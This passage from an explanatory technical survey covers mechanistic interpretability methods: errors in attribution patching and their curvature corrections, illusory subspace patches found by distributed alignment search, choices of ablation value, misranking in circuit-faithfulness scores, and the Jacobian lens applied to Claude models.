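where sⱼ is the attention weight on position j and gⱼ is the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. If every position with appreciable weight contributes equally, all the relevant differences are 0 and the gradient vanishes.

The gradient is correct here, because removing one score has no effect. The attention scores are redundant, like the two parts of the capped network. Edin and colleagues therefore alter the gradient so that it approximates the effect of removing several scores together. During the backward pass, they divide the scores by 2 before applying softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.3 to 3.9 per cent. Because that position's value differs from the other two, its larger weight keeps the gradient from vanishing.

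They found this redundancy in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience. Their full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also holds the normalisation factor fixed and halves gradients where two signals multiply. In tests on scoring input words, removing the softmax change usually made little difference, while removing either of the other two changes usually worsened the results more. The evidence that softmax redistribution occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is a main reason gradient methods fail.

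### Correcting for the curvature of the whole network

Instead of repairing one operation at a time, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error itself. They write the true effect minus the estimate as

error = ½δᵀHδ + Φ

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M, so δᵀHδ is the version of M″(a)δ² for vectors. The remainder Φ covers everything beyond the second order. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L along the path from a to a + δ, the remainder is no larger than L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.

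The first part of the error is computable without running the patch, so it can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score:

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable. For M(a) = a², R is 4/4 = 1, which correctly indicates an error as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of components. These included 89 per cent of all components with errors above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

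Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the component itself, for example how sharply a neuron's activation function bends, doesn't work as a warning that an estimate is wrong, though it would take less compute. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using local curvature to correct the estimates produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. For example, if a component outputs h = a and a later one computes y = h², the first component is linear, but its attribution-patching estimate is still wrong because the later component is nonlinear.

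Their correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the estimate. This doesn't require the whole Hessian. One backward pass finds the gradient, and a second differentiates the product of that gradient with δ, which gives Hδ directly. On Pythia-410M the corrected calculation took 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching. When δ is large, they divide the path into K equal steps and recalculate both derivatives at each:

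estimate = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)]

Here aₖ is the activation at the start of step k and ∇M is the gradient. The bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of K².

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual completion, and "greater-than", in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They swapped names in the indirect-object prompts and replaced one token at random in the others.

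For attention heads, one correction step reduced the median error by 72 to 90 per cent, for example from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent in GPT-2. For neurons measured before their activation function, the reduction was 56 to 67 per cent. Neurons measured after it improved by only 2 to 7 per cent, since the estimates were already fairly accurate. Results for the five heads with the largest true effects, which matter most to someone looking for a circuit, were more mixed. These are their average errors as a percentage of the range of true effects:

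| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The changes in activation on Pythia-410M were so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Taking more steps fixed the overshoot, but the error levelled off at around 18 per cent. The estimates should converge on the true effect as the steps get smaller, so curvature can't explain the remaining error.

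Better estimates also improved the rankings. On the greater-than task in GPT-2, the five heads with the highest estimates included 70.1 per cent of the true top five before correction and 83.2 per cent after five correction steps. On the indirect-object task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and one correction step raised its rank to 12th.

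Zhang and Wang describe obtaining the corrections for all components from one combined product, but this product would also include interactions between components. Suppose M = ab, and both a and b change from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, but the combined product would give each a correction of ½.

The bound on the remainder also fails at kinks. It assumes that the second derivative exists and changes at a bounded rate along the whole path, but the slope of 1 − max(0, 1 − a) jumps at the corner. Moving a from 2 to 0 gives an estimate of 0. Zhang and Wang's procedure automatically flags this estimate, but the correction is also 0. Dividing the path into K steps still helps, but one step always crosses the corner, so the error bound shrinks as 1/K rather than 1/K².

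Softmax and the activation functions in most current language models are smooth, but a smooth function can bend so sharply that L is too large for the limit to be useful. Zhang and Wang estimated L from three points on each path. The resulting limit held in 82 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, so three points sometimes missed the sharpest bends.

Exact patches measure the effect correctly whether or not the function has kinks. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for the others. This works because many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the correction reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same time to patch the highest-scoring neurons. Reusing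 errors from earlier prompts was less reliable. It reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent for factual completion, but increased it by 52 per cent for indirect objects in one Qwen model.

### What a perfect estimate would measure

A perfect correction to the gradient estimate would give the exact effect of patching one component. That effect is still only a measure of dependence, and it has the problems of cancellation and redundancy described in the previous two sections.

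Making a gradient estimate more accurate can hide a component's contribution. In the backup network, y = a + max(0, 1 − a), the backup is inactive when a = 1.2, so a supplies the whole output of 1.2. Setting a to 0 raises the backup to 1, so the exact effect is only −0.2. Plain attribution patching uses the slope at a = 1.2, which is 1, and gives −1.2. This is a poor estimate of the patch's effect, but it exactly equals the direct effect of a, because the inactive backup does not affect the gradient. Using five steps changes the estimate to −0.24, which is much closer to the exact effect but hides most of what a contributed.

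Nanda noticed something similar in GPT-2, where attribution patching can flag a head as important even when backup heads would fully compensate for its loss. Nanda suggests that this is in some ways an advantage, but it is an unreliable one because the error in the gradient estimate could equally have hidden the head.

The methods that best estimate the effects of single patches do not always find the best circuits. Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the largest single-head effects on 12 of 13 tasks. Yet Edin and colleagues report that GIM had the highest average score on a benchmark that measures how much of a model's performance a circuit recovers. On the indirect-object task in a small Qwen model, circuits built from GIM scored 2.02, while circuits built from exact patches of single edges scored 1.21. In GPT-2, the circuits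 built from exact patches scored slightly higher, with 2.30 against 2.24.

These scores show that exact single-edge effects can be a poor guide to which edges work well together. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that accurate estimates for individual components don't imply that a circuit made from them is faithful. The scores don't show that GIM finds the mechanism, however. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that oppose the correct answer, and GIM did no better than an integrated-gradients method on a second metric, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model.

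Even an accurate measurement of a component's effect does not reveal its role. Zhang and Wang describe head 11 in layer 4 as a duplicate-token head, which detects that a name has occurred before. Wang and colleagues, who mapped the indirect-object circuit, classified the same head as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The head's exact patching effect is 0.765 under either description. A researcher has to look at where the head attends and what it passes on to decide between them.

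## Interventions that change the computation they are meant to measure

Cancellation and redundancy can hide a component that contributes to the output. An intervention can also make a component appear to contribute when it does not, by changing the output through a route the model was not using. The experimenter then measures a real effect but attributes it to the wrong mechanism.

### Two coordinates and their diagonal

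Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, (c, d). The first tracks a concept, such as whether a sentence is about Paris (c = 1) or Rome (c = −1), but nothing later in the network depends on it. The network's output equals d, which is 0 on every normal input. The source prompt gives (1, 0) and the target prompt gives (−1, 0).

Patching the whole activation turns the target into (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Patching either coordinate alone also has no effect, because nothing reads the first and the second is 0 on both prompts.

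Now suppose the experimenter patches only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. A patch of this kind measures how far each activation extends along v and moves the target by the difference:

patched activation = target + (source·v − target·v) × v

Here source·v is 1/√2 and target·v is −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Adding √2 v = (1, 1) to the target gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), which raises the output from 0 to 1. The prompts differ along v because of the first coordinate, but the output rises because the intervention changes the second. No normal input produces (0, 1), so this result does not show that the diagonal normally carries the concept to the output.

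Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this error in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. In their terms, a direction is causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. A direction is dormant if swapping in values from other normal inputs has almost no effect, but setting it to some other value would have a large effect. The diagonal combines one direction of each kind.

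Researchers patch directions instead of single neurons because networks often spread information over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find a direction where patching makes the model give the answer that fits the source prompt. The training objective depends only on the model's outputs, so it does not favor a direction the model normally uses over one like the diagonal.

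### Name prediction and factual recall

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small as it performed indirect object identification. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names came first, and the name movers use that signal in later layers. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the signal in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

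This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation cannot affect the output. The researchers could therefore remove the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions and patch along the rest. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so when patching there, they removed the part that the name movers do not read.

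Each patch was meant to make the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. A 100 per cent reduction in the logit difference means the two logits are equal on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
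| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident of the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction. The three residual-stream patches, by contrast, had broadly similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

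They found similar results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

This helps to explain a puzzling result about ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing an MLP's output weights. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the edit's success score fell below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, though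 this is not a flaw in ROME as a method for changing the model.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, agree that such directions will be common in MLPs. But they reject the word "illusion" and regard the directions as facts about how the network represents information.

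Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper, with hidden units h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and output y = 2h2 + h3. The signal travels through h3, but the h3 direction has a disconnected part, because raising h3 by 0.8 while lowering h2 by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part and patched from x = 5 into x = 1, they calculated an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By their account, the test keeps only 20 per cent of the effect, so it rejects the correct direction.

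That calculation shortens the vector without rescaling it. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length raises the output to the full 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it eliminates the loss. The example still exposes a weakness in the test. The misleading direction in this network is the diagonal of h1 and h2, and removing its disconnected part leaves exactly the same vector, so that direction passes the test too. Because the genuine pathway runs through the same layer, any patch along the vector that the output reads also transfers the genuine signal. This is less of a concern for the MLP in GPT-2, where patching the whole layer had little effect.

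Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They interpret the 4.2 per cent of changed answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that a large fractional change in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues have the better case here, because the original logit difference averaged about 3.5 and the intervention removed nearly half of it, which is a substantial change.

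The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce the source prompt's answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents facts in general. This limitation matters less for the comparison with ROME, which also edits one fact at a time.

A deeper disagreement is about which coordinates to use. In the two-coordinate example, let p be the activation's component along (1, 1)/√2 and q its component along (1, −1)/√2. The output is then (p − q)/√2. Both p and q change with the concept, and their effects on the output cancel. In these coordinates, the network has two active pathways and no dormant one, and the diagonal patch changes p but not q.

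Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but consider it less likely in real models. Their argument implies that almost any MLP between two communicating components will contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs had strong signals that cancelled exactly. They also argue that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so researchers should not freely mix their activations when choosing coordinates.

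Under either description, if two pathways cancel on every normal input, deleting both changes no normal output, so the diagonal plays no part in explaining why the model picks the right name. Wu and colleagues are still right that the patch reveals something true, because someone editing the MLP could change the answer through that direction. The remaining dispute is mainly about how often learned directions mislead researchers in practice.

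Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose checking each learned patch against a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the two diagonals have effects of +1 and −1, and the whole activation has an effect of 0.

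On the CausalGym benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. Much of this kind of excess seems to come from the training objective, which usually rewards ever greater confidence in the source prompt's answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole stream.

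### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation can also change the computation, because the replacement value itself affects later components. Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or put later components in a state that never occurred in training.

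Suppose a component outputs h = 4 on half of all inputs and h = 6 on the rest, and the network computes |h − 5|. The output is always 1, so losing the distinction between 4 and 6 does not affect it. But zero ablation raises the output to 5, and mean ablation, which sets h to 5, lowers it to 0. Both effects are spoofing, meaning that they come entirely from inserting values of h that never occur on normal inputs. Resample ablation sets h to 4 or 6, so it correctly leaves the output at 1.

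Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's outputs closest to the full model's on average:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, normal output)

L measures the difference between two outputs. In the example, the best constant is 4 or 6. No other replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage than the best constant, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Li and Janson conclude that any additional damage from another such replacement comes from spoofing.

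The differences between methods are large in practice. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. A researcher can choose between the methods by asking which question the experiment needs to answer:

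| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if this component writes nothing? |
| Mean | What happens if its output is fixed at its average? |
| Resample | What happens if it carries information about some other input? |
| Optimal constant | How well can the rest of the model do without its information about the input? |
| Value from a chosen prompt | How does the output depend on this component's response to the difference between two prompts? |

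Optimal ablation is the best of these for measuring how much the model needs a component's information, but it doesn't measure any contribution that is the same on every input. In the first section's network, where an internal part always equals 3, zero ablation removes the whole output of 6, but optimal ablation sets the part to 3 and changes nothing. Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent without restricting it to values the component normally takes, so it could in principle preserve the output through a dormant pathway, much as DAS can change the output through one.

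### Replacing everything outside a circuit

A test of circuit faithfulness makes many replacements at once, which changes the circuit's inputs. Geng and colleagues call this change context distortion. It can cause a faithfulness score to rank the worse of two circuits of the same size higher, as described in the first section.

To test the score without a search method, they started from published circuits for four language tasks and from ten partly artificial models with known mechanisms. They removed between one component and 75 per cent of each circuit at random, and added the same number of components from outside it. For each pair of circuits, they compared the faithfulness scores with a separate measure of behaviour, usually how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts. The behaviour measure always used resample ablation. They counted a pair as misranked if the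 circuit with the better score behaved less like the full model.

When the faithfulness score also used resampling, it misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs of edited circuits on the four language tasks. For the automatically discovered circuits mentioned in the first section, the rates were 13.2 to 24.4 per cent.

Zero ablation was much worse on some tasks. On greater-than, the task of completing a year with a later one, it raised the misranking rate for edited circuits from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent. In the misranked pairs, the favoured circuit did an average of 25.5 percentage points worse on new prompts. In one of the artificial models, zero ablation misranked 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the known mechanism and an edited version.

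Geng and colleagues then tested whether the distorted inputs were responsible. They selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits that stayed misranked on new prompts. Without changing either circuit, they restored the full model's normal signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that made the score favour the better circuit on both the original and new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough.

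These reversals are good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking, but weaker evidence of how much misranking they explain overall, because the researchers chose persistent cases and tried up to 50 restorations for each. A restored signal can also give a circuit information that it could not have computed itself.

The behavioural test measures how circuits behave under resampling, not their mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so the "better" circuit may still compute its answers differently from the full model. The test is also biased towards resampling in comparisons between ablation methods. When the score replaces activations with zeros and the test replaces them with activations from other prompts, some of the disagreement may come from the difference in method. The misranking under resampling is harder to dismiss because the score and the test use the same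 kind of replacement.

### Staying within the model's normal range

If a patch replaces a whole layer's activations at every token position with those from another prompt of the same length, the rest of the run is identical to a normal run on the other prompt. This avoids abnormal combinations of activations, but it can't show which part of the layer mattered. Smaller patches can, though they combine activations from two different runs.

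Combining parts of normal activations can produce an abnormal one. Suppose normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods, including DAS, produce such departures from normal activations. They consider a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway.

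One of their examples shows how the same intervention can do either. A small network produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. One of its later units adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two and replaces negative results with 0, so it outputs 0 for all four inputs. A researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation to turn it into class A.

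On the first class B input, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit that is silent on normal inputs rises to 0.5, and it alone makes the network answer "A". On the second input, the network also answers "A", but through a unit that is active on one of the normal class A inputs. The success rate is 100 per cent despite this difference.

Grant and colleagues stress that a departure can be harmless to one claim and harmful to another. A hidden pathway is a serious objection to the claim that the network normally distinguishes the classes this way, but not to the narrower claim that adding the vector controls the answer.

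Measuring how far a patched activation lies from normal ones can fail badly as a safeguard. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off revealed which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest normal activation was worse than guessing at identifying those interventions. Successful interventions that used planted pathways tended to lie closer to normal activations than those that did not, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger a planted pathway.

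Liu and Chen did better by looking at what happened after the patch. They recorded the range of each later MLP neuron in normal runs that gave the same answer, then repeated the patched run with every neuron kept within its range and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when neurons in the planted pathway left their normal ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Checking combinations of neurons helped on some tasks but not all.

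Learned directions readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes relied mainly on those pathways. But in unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions by standard methods. The exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on a grammatical task depended on neurons outside their normal range.

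These low rates are evidence that standard methods rarely activate hidden pathways that the test can detect, but not that other kinds are rare. When the planted pathways used only neurons that stayed in range, the test flagged at most 2.6 per cent of the successes that used them. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token position, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess effects of DAS inside a network arise mostly through attention.

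To show that an intervention stays within the model's normal range, a researcher therefore needs to check the components after the patch as well as the patched activation. Later neurons and attention patterns should resemble those in normal runs with the same answer, both individually and in combination, and the effect should persist when the researcher keeps them within the range seen in those runs. If the patch is along a learned direction, its effect should also be no larger than that of patching the whole activation, and should not depend on a part of the direction that no later component reads.

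## The Jacobian lens: average sensitivity read as what a model is thinking

Gradients and patches usually measure what an activation does on a particular prompt. The Jacobian lens instead averages sensitivity over a thousand unrelated texts and uses the average to translate an activation into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They report most of their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

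One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but in the middle layers the lens gives a list of words with "spider" near the top. Gurnee and colleagues interpret such lists as the concepts the model is reasoning with. They compare them to the contents of a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes information available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

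### From a Jacobian to a list of words

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a layer and a token position in a text. Calculate the Jacobian from the residual stream there to the residual stream at the end of the model, for the same position and every later one.
2. Average these Jacobians over all starting positions, all the same or later positions, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, chosen to resemble the model's training data. This gives one fixed matrix, J, for each layer.
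3. Multiply a new activation h by J, as a stand-in for all the remaining layers, then apply the model's own final steps:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm is the final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix, which converts the stream into logits. Sorting the results gives a ranked list of tokens. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the lists noisier.)

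An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J and so assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer. It works well in late layers but often gives fragments of words in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, learns a map for each layer that best predicts the model's output. On a prompt where the model had to think of Mars to arrive at "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model onward, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens also recovered more of the known intermediate concepts than either of the other lenses on six kinds of task.

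Each row of W × J is a direction in the residual stream for one token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so mixtures of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be produced by mixing only a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. In the middle layers, the closest such mixture explains less than 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain.

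The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians across texts because a Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general disposition to output a word with effects specific to that text. On the spider prompt, strengthening the "spider" direction should make "8" more likely. In a story about a garden, it might make "web" more likely. In both contexts, the model may go on to output "spider", and the average is meant to keep that shared part.

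The readout therefore combines an activation from the current prompt with rates of change measured on other texts. It shows what such an activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later. It cannot show how the model uses the activation on this prompt, because the calculation leaves out what the later layers compute there.

### What survives the averaging

Suppose one direction changes a word's logit by +5 in one context and −5 in another, so its average effect is 0. A second direction changes the logit by +1 in both, for an average of 1. The lens keeps the second direction and loses the first, although the first has an effect five times as large in each context. A direction that marks a statement as false might behave like the first, making "no" more likely after one question and less likely after another. Losing such a direction is acceptable in a general dictionary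 of concepts, but not in an explanation of how the model answered either question.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express this preference as a product. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the averaged response is

size of Jv = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

- **Magnitude (a)** is the average size of the response, whichever way it points.
- **Lag coherence (ρ_τ)** measures, from 0 to 1, how well the responses at different later token positions agree.
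- **Context coherence (ρ_c)** measures, from 0 to 1, how well the responses in different contexts agree.

If each effect is the same at every later position, the first direction scores 5 × 1 × 0 = 0 and the second scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A direction that raised a logit at one position and lowered it equally at the next would also score 0, because its lag coherence would be 0. The lens is therefore better at picking out information that persists, such as a document's topic, than information that changes with every word, such as part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants that pick out the faster-changing information.

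A direction can have high context coherence without having a general effect. If a direction has an effect of +10 in one context and 0 in nine others, its average is 1, the same as for a direction with an effect of +1 in all ten. Its context coherence is also 1, because no context opposes the others. The median effect is 0 for the first direction and 1 for the second. Gurnee and colleagues found that lenses built from medians performed about as well as those built from means, which suggests that the overall results don't depend on a few extreme texts.

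Large effects are nevertheless unevenly spread within the texts. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the Jacobians between pairs of positions in the open model Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total squared size. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and such links mainly help to predict the next word. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

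When Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens using only the top 20 per cent of pairs, the average score for finding intermediate concepts rose from 18.7 to 22.1. This score counts the combinations of layer and position at which an expected concept ranks in the top ten. With only the top 1 per cent of pairs, it fell to 16.5. They also tried to separate next-word prediction from the broader concepts by leaving out each position's effect on itself, but this weakened both. They describe the work as in progress.

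They also prove that if activations followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the average later output. This would make the lens easy to interpret as a prediction, but the equality depends on the distribution. For example, the function h³ has slope 3h². If h follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations in transformers are far from normally distributed, with a few values vastly larger than the rest.

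According to their own theory, a direction that survives the averaging can account for almost none of the variance in activations or almost all of it. Suppose the activations in the example have a variance of 1 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second. The lens keeps only the second direction, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance. If the variances are swapped, that direction accounts for 99 per cent, but J stays the same, because how strongly the output responds to a direction doesn't depend on how much the activations normally vary along it.

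Ostrow and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the J-space's small share of variance. It would be equally consistent with a share of 90 per cent, so it doesn't explain why the share is small. It also weakens one of Gurnee and colleagues' uses of the figure, as evidence that the J-space has a limited capacity.

The theory correctly predicted the order in which the lens ranked three hidden variables in almost every small transformer that Ostrow and colleagues trained, but they tested it only on such toy models. They also use it to explain a readout from Claude. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the model copied the sentence correctly while "orange" appeared at the top of the lens's list. An average over later positions tends to pick out concepts that stay active throughout a task, so the persistence of concepts in the readout may partly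 result from how the method chooses its directions.

### Testing whether the model uses the words

Gurnee and colleagues used interventions to test whether the concepts in the readout affect the answer. Their main method swaps two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant". They calculate how much of each concept's direction the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When they did this at every token position, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

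They repeated the experiment on 50 factual questions with one unspoken intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. If these swaps had worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the direction for "8", both should have taken effect at the same depth. Similarly, while Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

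The researchers also tested whether the J-space carries more of the effect than the rest of the activation. For each unspoken concept, they averaged the activations on several prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into the part that lens directions could reproduce, which held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's figure fell to 6 per cent when they froze the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of its effect had apparently come from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space.

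In a similar test, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part put the replacement among the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. But the researchers scaled both parts to the same size. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and so had about a quarter of the original vector's length, which means that equal scaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The test shows that the J-space part has more effect when the two parts are the same size, but not how much each contributes at its natural size.

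If the model uses one shared representation of a concept, the same swap should work for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. A hidden pathway of the kind Liu and Chen planted might produce one right answer, but is much less likely to produce three different ones. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, but a double-strength swap no longer just exchanges the amounts already present, so the extra successes are weaker evidence about normal processing. Failures were more common where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

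### Continuing in Spanish after a swap to French

The clearest separation between appearing in the readout and affecting the output comes from an experiment with eight passages. In each, the language was obvious but the passage never named it. Gurnee and colleagues asked different questions about each passage and swapped its language for another at the token positions of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

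| Task | Original response | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

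Across the eight passages, the intervention changed the model's answers in essentially every trial when the task was to name the language or reason from it, but it hardly affected how the model continued the passage or spotted the inserted sentence. The name of the language appeared in the readout at similar rates for all the tasks. A researcher who saw "Spanish" in the readout during the continuation task therefore could not conclude from that alone that it was guiding the model's choice of words.

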